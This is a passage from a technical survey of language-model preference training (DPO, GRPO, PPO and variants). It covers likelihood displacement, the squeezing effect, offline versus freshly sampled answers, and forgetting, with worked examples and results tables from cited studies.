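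For longer answers they derive a similarity score, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES):

CHES = H_w · H_l − |H_w|²

H is the sum of an answer's hidden representations over all its tokens. The score has the same form as the gradient condition above but uses representations instead of gradients, and a high score predicts that the right answer's probability will fall. To test this prediction, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The higher a group's scores, the more the probability of its preferred answers fell, and in the lowest-scoring groups it rose. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict displacement.

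A verifier's pairs always contain one right and one wrong answer, but the model can still represent the two very similarly. In the pencil problem, the wrong solution, which reaches 46 − 9 = 37, matches the correct one almost word for word. Displacement in mathematics is not always harmful, because a correct solution can take many forms and the probability lost by one may go to another. On GSM8K, DPO alone raised accuracy even though it made the right answers in the training pairs less likely.

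### Safety training that reduced refusals

In the study's most striking result, training two chat models with DPO to refuse unsafe requests made them refuse less often. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. Refusals counted as better, and a reward model broke ties. After DPO on these pairs, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Rates on the test prompts fell by similar amounts.

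Both models already refused most of the requests, so for more than 70% of the prompts the preferred and rejected answers were both refusals. Training lowered the probability of one refusal to favour another, and some of that probability shifted to compliant answers. Razin and colleagues also trained separately on pairs with two compliant answers, which had the same harmful effect.

The models had written all of these answers themselves, so sampling from the model once, before training, does not prevent displacement. Exact-match marking would rule out the ties because it gives two right answers the same mark and so never pairs them. Ranking right answers by length or style would bring the ties back.

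### Where the lost probability goes

In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) tracked many possible answers during DPO, including rephrased versions of the preferred and rejected ones. None of them became more likely. Because probabilities must sum to one, outputs they weren't tracking must have become more likely. They explain this by the squeezing effect, in which training pushes down a token and most of the freed probability goes to whichever other token was already most likely.

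It follows from the changes in the logits that Zhu and colleagues worked out. A penalty raises every other token's logit in proportion to that token's own probability, so the favourite gets the largest boost. The table applies one step of size 1 against the log-probability of the penalised opening, in a model that usually opens the pencil problem by adding:

| Opening | Before | After penalising "4 − 12" | After penalising "4 + 12" |
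|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 12 (right) | 20% | 13.9% | 28.0% |
| 12 + 12 + 12 + 12 (right) | 9% | 5.6% | 11.3% |
| 4 + 12 (wrong) | 70% | 80.3% | 59.5% |
| 4 − 12 (wrong) | 1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

Penalising the rare mistake lowers its probability by less than one percentage point but takes nearly ten points from the two right openings, and the lost probability goes to the common mistake. Penalising the common mistake instead raises the probability of both right openings. Ren and Sutherland prove that, in this simple setting, the most likely token other than the penalised one always gains probability. They also report that the effect tends to get worse as the penalised token gets rarer and the distribution more peaked.

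This matters most for stored pairs. A model seldom samples answers to which it assigns very low probability, so policy optimisation seldom penalises them. A stored wrong answer from another model or a person may have very low probability from the start, but DPO still gives it the full initial weight of 0.5, because the weight depends on the change since the reference model, not on the probability itself. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) adds that the weight often fails to shrink enough even for wrong answers that the model rejects easily, so the downward push on their probability stays large and noisy.

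DPO also pushes the right answer up, which works against the squeeze. If both pushes acted on the same position and every logit could move independently, the right token would always gain. But real models share weights across tokens and positions, and once two answers diverge, the penalty applies to text that the right answer does not contain. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the effect is more complicated in practice. Their proof covers logistic regression with fixed features. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) adopts the same simplification, on the grounds that several of the simplified model's predictions have been observed in the fine-tuning of real language models.

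### Answers that no pair mentions

The probability can also go to answers outside the training data. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, base a theorem on this possibility that compares two sets of policies. One contains every policy that minimises the DPO loss on a preference dataset. The other contains every policy that results from fitting a reward model to the same dataset and then using PPO to maximise its reward minus the KL penalty. The theorem states that PPO's set is a proper subset of DPO's, so DPO can reach every solution that PPO can, and some others.

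The proof that DPO's set contains PPO's uses the same algebra as the derivation of DPO. Any policy defines a reward, β times its log-ratio, and the policy's DPO loss equals the reward model's loss for that reward. Therefore, a policy optimal for a best-fitting reward model also minimises the DPO loss.

To show that DPO's set is larger, Xu and colleagues give an example with three possible answers and a single training pair, in which the first answer beats the second:

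| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO's policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If a and b are the probabilities of the first two answers, the DPO loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β). It reaches its minimum whenever b = 0, however the remaining probability is divided. PPO's best policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by a positive factor, so it can never choose the third answer, whose reference probability is zero.

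The example depends heavily on the third answer having a reference probability of exactly zero. A language model gives every token some probability, so its reference probabilities are never exactly zero. Suppose the third answer's is 0.001. No pair includes this answer, so the data don't determine its reward. If the reward model happens to score it 1 point above the first answer, then with β = 0.1 PPO's best policy chooses it about 98% of the time. More generally, when the reference model gives every answer some probability, any policy that minimises the DPO loss is also optimal for some best-fitting reward model. With an unrestricted reward model, the converse also holds.

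The other weak point is the reliance on exact minimisation. The loss in the example reaches its minimum only when the second answer's probability is zero, which no finite training achieves. Many policies come close to the minimum, and the path of training determines which one the model reaches. With three independent logits, gradient descent raises the first, lowers the second and leaves the third unchanged, so the third answer loses probability. The third answer can gain probability only if the model shares parameters between answers, as in the experiments of Razin and colleagues.

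Xu and colleagues also ran a small simulation in which the reference model gave every answer a nonzero probability. Two small neural networks, one for the policy and one for the reward, learned from a few preferences over eight prompts and eight answers. DPO raised the probability of one answer that was missing from the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model overrated such answers too, but the KL penalty kept PPO from favouring them. The theorem is therefore best read as a warning that a fixed set of pairs can leave the probabilities of other answers unconstrained. Policy optimisation has a further advantage when a verifier supplies the reward, because the verifier scores the third answer as soon as the model writes it.

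Their test on language models used SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for safety and helpfulness. They marked the more helpful answer as preferred if both answers were safe, and otherwise the safer one. They then trained a Llama-2-7B model that had already been through general instruction tuning, and scored its helpfulness relative to a published model.

| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
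|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO on stored pairs | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| … after fine-tuning on the dataset's safe answers | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| … and without pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8% | +2.46 |
| … and without pairs of two safe answers | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| DPO on new answers, first round | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| DPO on new answers, fourth round | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | +1.69 |

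Fine-tuning on the safe answers made the model's own outputs more like the stored data and raised safety by 16 points. Dropping pairs with matching safety labels raised it by another 24 points. This fits the refusal experiment, where pairs of the same type had the highest similarity scores. Repeated rounds of training on new answers then closed the gap with PPO in safety but not in helpfulness. Most of DPO's failure in this test therefore came from the data. The remaining difference could come from the loss, or from how a learned reward model combined two goals into one ranking. Xu and colleagues found a wider gap on programming problems.

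### Policy optimisation is not immune

GRPO's first update on a batch is proportional to s̄₊ − s̄₋, the mean gradient of the right answers minus that of the wrong ones. As in the case at the start of this section, the right answers lose probability on average when s̄₊ · s̄₋ exceeds |s̄₊|². This can happen with eight samples, but not with unlimited samples from the current model, because the two mean gradients would then point in opposite directions.

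Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, measured how often lowering wrong answers also lowers right ones. They call it lazy likelihood displacement when right answers become less likely or barely more likely. For each question, they sampled eight answers and kept the question if some were right and some were wrong. They then made one GRPO update, recorded the change in the average log-probability of the right answers, and reset the model before the next question.

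Right answers lost probability on a significant share of AIME questions in a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Many right answers gained very little on MATH in two Qwen models. When Deng and colleagues removed the penalty on wrong answers, the gains were often several times larger. On the questions with the smallest gains, the wrong answers were nearly correct or had the correct result in the wrong format.

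The comparison makes training on right answers alone look better than it is, because it measures the likelihood of the same answers that the update has just reinforced. A model can learn to repeat eight particular solutions without solving more problems. Over a full training run, removing the penalty on wrong answers reduced the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on five benchmarks from 41.1% to 39.8%. On some questions, the penalty also increased the gains in the right answers' likelihood.

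Deng and colleagues therefore reduced the penalty only on selected tokens. Their method, negative token hidden reward (NTHR), scores each token of a wrong answer by how strongly its representation and prediction error match those of the tokens in the right answers. The highest-scoring tokens often belonged to correct steps. Removing the penalty on them raised the likelihood of right answers much more than removing it on randomly chosen tokens. Average benchmark scores were 0.8 to 2.4 points higher than with GRPO. The largest gain, for a 3-billion-parameter model, came mainly from five more correct answers on a 40-problem contest, and that model's score on MATH-500 fell by a point.

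The problem is much more serious for models that use a search engine. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train four Qwen2.5 models with 3 or 7 billion parameters to answer factual questions by searching Wikipedia. Training collapsed within 300 updates on all four. In the run they analysed, rewards rose at first while the likelihood of right answers stayed flat. From about update 60, that likelihood declined steadily while rewards kept rising. After update 120, it dropped sharply, the gradients exploded and the reward fell. In single-update tests on the 3-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model, right answers became less likely for more than half of the questions between updates 120 and 140.

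Much of the trouble arose because GRPO penalised every part of a failed attempt, including good searches. By update 140, the first search in about 60% of wrong answers had retrieved the same documents as a right answer's search. Since the model already gave those searches high probability, the penalty spread that probability over many other tokens, and entropy rose steeply. This is the reverse of the squeezing effect, which comes from penalising a rare token, and it resembles what Tang and colleagues saw when they penalised likely tokens. Earlier work had found PPO more stable on such tasks, possibly because its value model can score a good search separately from the bad conclusion that follows it.

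The proposed remedy, LLDS, adds a penalty when a search or other action in an answer with a non-negative advantage becomes less likely than it was under the previous policy. The penalty applies only to the tokens whose probability fell. A weight of 0.01 delayed one model's collapse from about update 200 to 220, and a weight of 0.2 prevented it. For the 7-billion-parameter base model, the average score on seven question-answering benchmarks rose from 35.0% with GRPO, measured at the best checkpoint before the collapse, to 48.0% with LLDS. These results are good evidence that protecting right answers stabilises training, but weaker evidence that the falling probability of right answers caused the collapse, since a general limit on how much the model can change might also have helped.

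### Keeping the right answer likely

The simplest remedy for DPO is to add a fine-tuning term that directly raises the probability of the right answer, as Pang and colleagues did. In an experiment by Razin and colleagues, this term also stopped the drop in refusals, though filtering the data worked better.

**DPO-Positive**, which Pal and colleagues introduced in *Smaug* (2024), penalises the right answer's decline inside the loss. With ρ for the log-ratio, as before, it is

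L = −log σ( β [ ρ_w − ρ_l − λ max(0, −ρ_w) ] )

The last term is zero as long as the right answer is at least as likely as it was under the reference model. With β = 0.1 and λ = 5, log-ratios of +2 for the right answer and −8 for the wrong one still give a loss of 0.313. Log-ratios of −2 and −12 now give 0.693, the same loss as before training. Unlike the fine-tuning term, which keeps pushing the right answer's probability up, this penalty only restores it to its starting level. Pal and colleagues attributed displacement to pairs that differ by only a few edits, but Razin and colleagues found in their tests that the number of edits poorly predicted which pairs caused it.

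**DPO-Shift** (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) weakens the push on the wrong answer by multiplying that answer's log-ratio by a factor f slightly below 1. In the example with gradients of length 1 and 2, setting f = 0.8 turns the right answer's fall of 0.2 into a rise of 0.04, but the gap between the answers grows by 2.04 instead of 2.6. Yang and colleagues show that, after one small step, the right answer ends up likelier than under DPO whenever g_w · g_l is positive, which held for 71% of the UltraFeedback test pairs. The gap ends up smaller than under DPO if g_w · g_l is also less than |g_l|², which held for 82% of the pairs.

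With f = 0.95, Llama 3-8B gave the preferred test answers an average probability per token of about 22%, compared with 5% after ordinary DPO. It is less clear that the model's own answers improved. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4o grades conversations, only seven of the 16 settings tested beat DPO for Llama, and only three of 16 did for Qwen 2-7B. Strong shifts were harmful, and f = 0.5 scored well below DPO on both models. None of these tests used a verifier.

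**Filtering** removes the pairs that cause the problem. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores, after correcting for length, and refusal rates rose above their starting level. Keeping up to 15% worked about equally well, but refusals fell again when they kept more. Filtering could have a serious drawback in mathematics, because it would tend to discard pairs whose answers differ in a single step, such as 4 × 12 = 46 against 4 × 12 = 48, and these pairs show most precisely where the model went wrong.

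Ren and Sutherland derived a remedy from the squeezing effect: fine-tune the model on both the right and the wrong answer before penalising the wrong one. This initially makes the wrong answer more likely, which moves it out of the low-probability region where a penalty does the most damage.

**Surgical Post-Training** deliberately uses near-identical pairs and changes the loss. Lin and Han (2026), in *Surgical Post-Training*, had Qwen3-8B attempt mathematics problems, then asked a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to correct the wrong solutions with as few edits as possible. They argue that ranking suits matters of taste, where it is enough for one answer to be better, but that a right answer should become likely in its own right. In their DPO runs, the log-ratio of the corrected answers stopped growing while that of the wrong ones plunged. Their loss classifies each answer separately:

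L = −log σ(βρ_w) − log σ(−βρ_l)

For log-ratios of −2 and −12, DPO pushes both answers with a weight of 0.27. The binary loss pushes the right answer up with a weight of 0.55 and the wrong one down with 0.23. A variant subtracts a moving average of the two implicit rewards, so that the upward push does not fade too early. All the methods below trained on the same 4,000 or so corrected problems:

| Training | Six mathematics benchmarks | Instruction following |
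|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 83.0% |
| Fine-tuning on corrected answers | 50.5% | 80.0% |
| DPO | 46.9% | 84.7% |
| Binary loss | 51.5% | 85.8% |
| Binary loss with moving average | 52.1% | 84.8% |

DPO did not improve the model's mathematics, but it preserved the model's other skills better than fine-tuning did. Lin and Han attribute this preservation to the log-ratio, whose effect on training weakens once an answer's probability has moved far enough from its value under the reference model. GRPO also reached higher scores when it started from their trained model, for example 41.3% instead of 36.3% on AIME 2024.

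The case against ranking is weaker than the table suggests. When Lin and Han compared their method with DPO plus a fine-tuning term, the two differed by only 0.4 to 1.4 points on three mathematics contests, about as much as results vary between runs. Pang and colleagues had already obtained large gains in reasoning with the same combination. In both studies, DPO alone lacked a way to keep the right answer's likelihood from falling, and a binary loss is one of several ways to do that. The experiments also used models of at most 8 billion parameters, and the right answers came from a stronger model.

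Frequent new samples may make these additions unnecessary. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that the likelihood of the preferred answers barely fell when DPO trained on newly sampled answers, and that adding the fine-tuning term did not help. The squeezing effect may explain this, since penalizing very unlikely answers does the most harm, and wrong answers that the model has just written are rarely that unlikely.

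## Stored answers versus freshly sampled ones

When GRPO on fresh answers scores higher than DPO on stored pairs, the cause could be the loss or the age of DPO's data. Lanchantin and colleagues separated the two by training with DPO on stored, periodically refreshed and completely fresh answers, and comparing these runs with GRPO on fresh answers.

### One loss at four refresh rates

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 260,000 problems from NuminaMath, a collection of competition mathematics. The verifier accepted equivalent forms of a result, such as 0.5 for 2/4. One copy of the model wrote answers while a second copy trained on them. The first copy received the second's weights after every s updates, with s = 1 for online training. In the offline run the first copy never changed, so all the answers came from the original model. For each problem, DPO used one right and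 one wrong answer, each picked at random.

| Training | MATH-500 | NuminaMath test set | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 33.9% | 23.7% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 36.4% | 28.8% |
| DPO, refreshed every 100 updates | 58.9% | 39.3% | 35.1% |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 39.6% | 32.9% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 38.8% | 33.6% |

On MATH-500, training on fresh answers raised DPO's score by 5.0 points. Replacing DPO with GRPO while keeping the answers fresh changed the score by 0.6 points, less than the standard error. The standard errors come from sampling 50 solutions per problem and leave out variation between training runs, so the ordering of the last four rows means little.

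With a refresh every 100 updates, the answers came from a model up to 100 updates out of date, but the scores were as good as with s = 1. Each update used 64 problems, so there was one refresh for every 6,400 problems, which is under 3% of the training set.

In the mathematics experiment, Lanchantin and colleagues also updated DPO's reference model in the semi-online and online runs, but kept the original in the offline run. Part of the 5-point difference could therefore come from a weaker constraint to stay close to the starting model. Their second experiment, on following general instructions, helps to rule this out as the whole explanation, because every DPO run in it kept the original reference model.

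In that experiment, the model answered 1,000 prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT. A reward model scored the answers, and the best and worst answers to each prompt formed a pair for DPO. The table shows the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 as judge, and the score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, with GPT-4o as judge.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
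|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3% | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2% | 38.2 |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 81.6% | 43.0 |
| DPO, refreshed every 5 updates | 78.7% | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1% | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2% | 54.3 |

Training on stored answers again did much worse than training on freshly sampled ones, and neither online loss was better on both benchmarks. With 32 prompts per update and 1,500 updates, training went through the prompts about 47 times. The offline run reused the same stored answers on every pass, while the online runs sampled new ones, so repetition may explain some of offline DPO's deficit.

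### Why the two losses came out level

The close scores of online DPO and GRPO are less surprising given the version of GRPO used in these experiments. Like Dr. GRPO, it subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. It also makes only one update per batch, so the ratios and the clip have no effect. The first step of this version points in the same direction as DPO's when DPO trains on every pair.

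Lanchantin and colleagues also averaged the DPO loss over all combinations of right and wrong answers, which gave about the same validation reward as using one random pair. This agrees with the finding that 2-GRPO needs only two rollouts per prompt. Adding GRPO's loss, scaled by 0.01 or 0.001, to the all-pairs loss made no substantial difference either. If the gradients of the two losses are nearly parallel, adding one to the other mostly changes the step size.

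The study covers one starting model and does not test GRPO on older answers. Lanchantin and colleagues kept GRPO strictly on-policy because the proof behind PPO's correction for older data applies to advantages for single steps, whereas GRPO assigns one advantage to a whole answer. Their results therefore support conclusions about how stored and fresh answers affect DPO, and about how the two losses compare on fresh answers, but not about how GRPO would perform on the stored answers that held DPO back.

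### Why fresh answers might help

When a verifier marks a new answer, it adds new information to the training data. If the model stops writing 48 for the pencil problem and starts writing 37, a fresh sample lets the verifier mark 37 wrong. This alone may explain the gap in mathematics.

The benefit of fresh samples is harder to explain when a reward model scores them, because the reward model learned from the same stored preferences that DPO could have used directly. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* proves that, under three assumptions, fitting a reward model and then running reinforcement learning gives the same policies as DPO, however few of the possible answers the stored data covers. The assumptions are that the reward model and the policy can represent exactly the same reward functions, that the policy class contains the best solutions, and that optimisation is perfect.

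The paper's experiments, which trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts using the DPO loss throughout, do not match the theorem. For online training, the model generated 25 summaries of each post, a reward model trained on the stored human preferences ranked them, and the model was then trained with DPO on the top and bottom ones. After offline DPO, the 1.4-billion-parameter model beat the human-written summaries 49.7% of the time, according to GPT-4o. A second pass over the same pairs raised this to 52.2%, while using fresh summaries for the second pass raised it to 59.3% without any new human labels.

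One explanation is that offline methods such as DPO and IPO need preference data that covers a wider range of answers than online methods need, as Song and colleagues proved in 2024. The KL penalty in the original objective is an average over the model's own answers. DPO never samples those answers, so it can keep the model near the reference only where the stored pairs resemble what the model might write. This explanation holds only if the KL penalty affects performance and the model can produce answers that the pairs leave out.

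*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* argues that coverage only partly explains the gap. Adding to DPO a KL penalty measured on fresh samples does not completely close it, and SimPO does well on several benchmarks without a reference model.

In 2024, Yunhao Tang and colleagues concluded instead from their experiments on the gap that feedback on the model's own samples adds information that a fixed dataset lacks. This can be true only if the source of the feedback has information that the stored data does not contain. A verifier has the reference result or the tests, but, as *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* objects, a reward model fitted to the stored preferences has no further information about what people prefer.

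The paper's preferred explanation is a generation–verification gap, meaning that judging an answer is simpler than writing a good one. A network then needs fewer preferences to learn to judge answers than to learn to write them. Reinforcement learning only has to search among the policies that are best for some simple reward, while DPO has to search among all policies. The explanation holds only if the true reward is simpler than the best policy and networks need less data to learn simpler functions.

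Two tests removed the gap between judging and writing, and the benefit of fresh samples almost vanished in both:

- **Two-word summaries** are about as easy to write as to judge. Offline DPO won 21.9% of comparisons, and a further round on fresh samples raised this only to 23.2%.
- **ROUGE-L** measures how much of a hidden reference summary appears, in order, in the model's summary. Judging by it requires knowing the reference, and anyone who knows the reference can simply copy it. The score was 0.354 with offline DPO and 0.352 after fresh samples.

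The first test does not separate the explanations well. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full ones, so stored pairs cover more of them, and the same result would follow from the coverage argument. The second test separates the explanations better. Its stored summaries came from the policy itself, but so did those in another experiment, which used GPT-4o as the labeller. There, adding a round of fresh samples to offline DPO raised the win rate from 56.8% to 65.2%.

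None of this carries over directly to a verifier that is a program, because such a verifier doesn't have to be learned. The hypothesis concerns how efficiently a model can learn from a limited set of human preferences. A program can label as many answers as computing power allows.

### What happens when samples feed back

Fresh sampling also creates a loop, since the model's answers shape the next model, which writes the next answers. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) analyses this loop for IPO. In the paper's model, two settings control the loop: how much of the data comes from the current policy, and how closely the reference model follows that policy.

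The second setting can matter a lot. Suppose two answers, A and B, are equally likely at first, and people prefer A 70% of the time. With IPO's τ at 1, the target gap between the two log-ratios in each round is 0.2.

| Reference model in each round | Final probability of A |
|---|---|
| Always the original | 55% |
| Mostly the latest policy (weight of 0.9) | 88% |
| Always the latest policy | approaches 100% |

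When the reference is always the latest policy, every round adds another 0.2, and after 25 rounds A has a probability of 99%, even though people still prefer B in 30% of comparisons. Chen and colleagues prove that with this updating reference, the top answer eventually takes all the probability if preferences form a consistent, strict ranking. If preferences run in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors, the policy can oscillate forever. When there are more than two answers, a larger share of the model's own samples strengthens both tendencies. A fixed reference or some outside data weakens them. Chen and colleagues found similar behaviour for DPO.

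The experiments trained no language model. They simulated the loop on sets of four answers, using preferences built from human ratings. A verifier's marks also differ from the rankings in the theorem, because they contain no circles and all right answers tie. If a tie counts as a 50% preference, an exact IPO round multiplies the probability of every right answer by the same factor. The loop would then remove wrong answers without favouring one right method over another.

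Entropy still fell sharply in Lanchantin and colleagues' online and semi-online mathematics runs, with both DPO and GRPO. This is probably because they drew only a small number of samples per problem, which favours common methods even when the answers are fresh.

### What training changes in the weights

Accuracy is a coarse way to compare training methods, so in *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) compared how the methods changed the model's weights. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them. The offline methods used answers from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which wrote four for each of about 40,000 mathematics problems. The online methods used answers sampled from the model being trained.

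The table gives the cosine of the angle between each correction and the one from ordinary fine-tuning on all the teacher's answers, right and wrong. The cosine is 1 if the two corrections point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

| Training | Source of the answers | Cosine with fine-tuning | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 94.0% |
| Fine-tuning | Teacher | 1 | 87.6% |
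| Offline GRPO | Teacher | about 0.74 | 87.3% |
| DPO | Teacher | about 0.06 | 94.2% |
| Online GRPO | Current model | 0.025 | 93.7% |

Dropping the teacher's mistakes from fine-tuning hardly changed the direction of the update (cosine 0.98). About 67% of the length of offline GRPO's correction was perpendicular to fine-tuning's, compared with 99.8% for online GRPO. Nikolich and colleagues conclude that on-policy sampling, more than the group-relative loss, moves the update away from fine-tuning.

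However, a cosine near zero between two updates does not by itself show that two methods teach different things. When ordinary fine-tuning was repeated with a different random seed, the two updates had a cosine of between 0.07 and 0.36, depending on the learning rate. Yet blending the two models caused no loss of performance, so they had learned much the same solution. Online GRPO and online DAPO, which are closely related methods, also produced nearly perpendicular updates, with a cosine of −0.16. The contrast between offline and online GRPO is more meaningful because the main comparison used the same seed for both.

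DPO scored much higher on GSM8K than the other offline methods, mostly because they made the model worse. The model scored 94.0% before training, and with DPO it scored 93.5% in the main experiment and 94.2% in the one shown here. DPO also used a learning rate ten times smaller than the other offline methods and only about 1,800 pairs, while most of the others used 75,000 answers. Its correction was about 13 times smaller than fine-tuning's, and a change that small could preserve accuracy whichever loss was used. Learning rate may also explain part of the unusual direction of DPO's update, because when Nikolich and colleagues changed the learning rate of ordinary fine-tuning by a factor of ten, the direction of its update changed too.

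### Policy gradients on stale answers

DPO can switch from stored to fresh answers without changing its loss. Switching policy optimisation from fresh to stored answers looks harder to justify, because the usual derivation needs answers from the current model. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, found a derivation that doesn't require answers from the current model.

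It begins with DPO's objective, but with the current model π_now as the reference. For any two answers to a prompt, the best policy π satisfies

r₁ − β log [π(y₁ | x) / π_now(y₁ | x)] = r₂ − β log [π(y₂ | x) / π_now(y₂ | x)]

This holds whoever wrote the answers. Yao and colleagues square the difference between the two sides, add up the squares over all pairs in a group, and take one gradient step from the current model. At that point every log-ratio is zero, and the step is proportional to

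Σᵢ (rᵢ − mean reward) ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

This is GRPO's update without the division by the standard deviation. DPO and group-relative REINFORCE can therefore start from the same formula for the best policy. REINFORCE takes one step towards that policy, then starts again with a new reference policy.

The derivation makes stale answers legitimate but does not guarantee a good outcome, as an example from Yao and colleagues shows. A model chooses among three answers and trains only on stored samples:

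| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Share of the stored samples | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Change in logit per step | −0.174 | +0.132 | +0.042 |

Each answer's change is its share multiplied by its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward of 0.58. The stored samples never change, so every step is the same, and the second answer ends up with all the probability although the third is better. Fresh samples would correct this error because, as the second answer gained probability, the average reward would approach 0.8 and the second answer's advantage would vanish, while the third answer's would stay positive.

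If a verifier scores right answers 1 and wrong answers 0, the same arithmetic never selects a wrong answer, because only right answers get a positive change. It selects the right answer that was most common in the stored data. For example, if 30% of stored solutions correctly multiply 4 by 12 and 5% correctly add 12 four times, the model ends up always multiplying.

Yao and colleagues suggest two remedies, limiting each update and choosing or weighting the data. They tested the first by removing or changing parts of GRPO while training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K. Removing the ratio u_t, which is meant to correct for the age of the answers, made almost no difference, even with stale data. Removing the clip as well made training collapse. Widening the clip range from 0.8–1.2 to 0.4–3.0 sped up learning without harming stability, except in a stress test in which every answer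 came from the initial model. Clipping therefore seems to matter because it limits how much the model changes. Most of the evidence is training curves for small models, and the analysis does not guarantee that the policy improves.

The second remedy was to drop some of the wrong answers or give high-reward answers more weight. On GSM8K, both versions worked about as well as the wider clip, with fresh and stale data.

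Other studies also find that old answers remain useful but have drawbacks. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) reports that raising the number of updates per batch from 4 to 16 lowered the average accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO, DAPO and GSPO (a variant that uses one ratio for the whole answer). Even with 16 updates, 80% to 95% of tokens passed the paper's test for being effectively on-policy, which may be why training still works. *BAPO* (2025) reports that entropy falls faster as the data gets older.

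*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) traces the damage to a small group of tokens from wrong answers that are already much less likely under the current model than under the sampling model. The usual clip blocks further penalties on these tokens, but with old data it also blocks many useful updates. Widening the clip range to 0 to 5 restored fast early learning but let the harmful penalties through. The squeezing effect would also give reason to expect trouble with these tokens, since they have become unlikely.

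Developers who train on old answers therefore usually either cap the delay at a value found by trial and error or change the objective so that it tolerates older data, according to *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026). In the experiments on mathematics, DPO still worked with answers up to 100 updates old, but no GRPO run there had the same delay, so the results don't show which loss tolerates old answers better.

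### Whether fresh answers reduce forgetting

Training a model on a new task can damage skills it already had, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared fine-tuning on external answers with GRPO on freshly sampled ones. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, instruction following and programming. They ran dozens of settings for each method and compared the best trade-offs between new-task and benchmark performance. At equal accuracy on the new task, the model trained with GRPO kept much more of its old skills, even without a KL penalty.

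The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and the trained model, measured on prompts from the new task. It accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting across methods in a small image-classification experiment, and 71% in language models. The size of the change in the weights was a much poorer predictor.

The pencil problem shows why fresh answers keep this divergence low. Suppose the model multiplies correctly 30% of the time, correctly adds 12 four times 5% of the time, and is wrong the other 65%. Keeping only its right answers gives a policy that multiplies 86% of the time and adds 14% of the time. Its KL divergence from the original model is log(1/0.35) = 1.05, and Shenfeld and colleagues prove that no other policy that is always right has a lower one. A teacher's dataset might instead contain only solutions by repeated addition. A model that learned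 to imitate them would be just as accurate, but its divergence would be log(1/0.05) = 3.0.

GRPO also differs from fine-tuning in that it penalises wrong answers, and Lai and colleagues had credited this for the reduced forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues tested both explanations on the chemistry questions with four methods:

| | Right answers only | Right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh answers | REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 | GRPO |
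| External answers | Fine-tuning | SimPO |

The two methods that trained on fresh answers both caused little forgetting, while SimPO caused about as much as fine-tuning did. The source of the answers therefore mattered more than the negative gradient. However, SimPO's wrong answers came from another model, and its right ones from the fine-tuning data. The test did not include a contrastive loss on fresh answers, or on answers the model wrote before training began, as in the offline DPO run on mathematics. Answers the model wrote before training start out close to what it would write anyway, and might cause much less forgetting than a teacher's.

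Training on stored answers can preserve old skills as well as training on fresh ones if the stored answers are close enough to what the model would produce. In the image experiment, fine-tuning on the correct labels that diverged least from the original model preserved old skills better than reinforcement learning did. Fine-tuning on the outputs of a model already trained with reinforcement learning gave the same trade-off between learning the new task and keeping old skills as reinforcement learning itself.

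A model can also lose skills when it trains on fresh answers. When Lanchantin and colleagues used online DPO to train only on conversational prompts, the model's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. That run had a KL coefficient of 0.01, a tenth of the value used for mathematics, so the model was freer to move away from its starting point. Training on conversations and mathematics together, with the same coefficient, raised MATH-500 accuracy to 57.3%.

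## Compute cost and training stability

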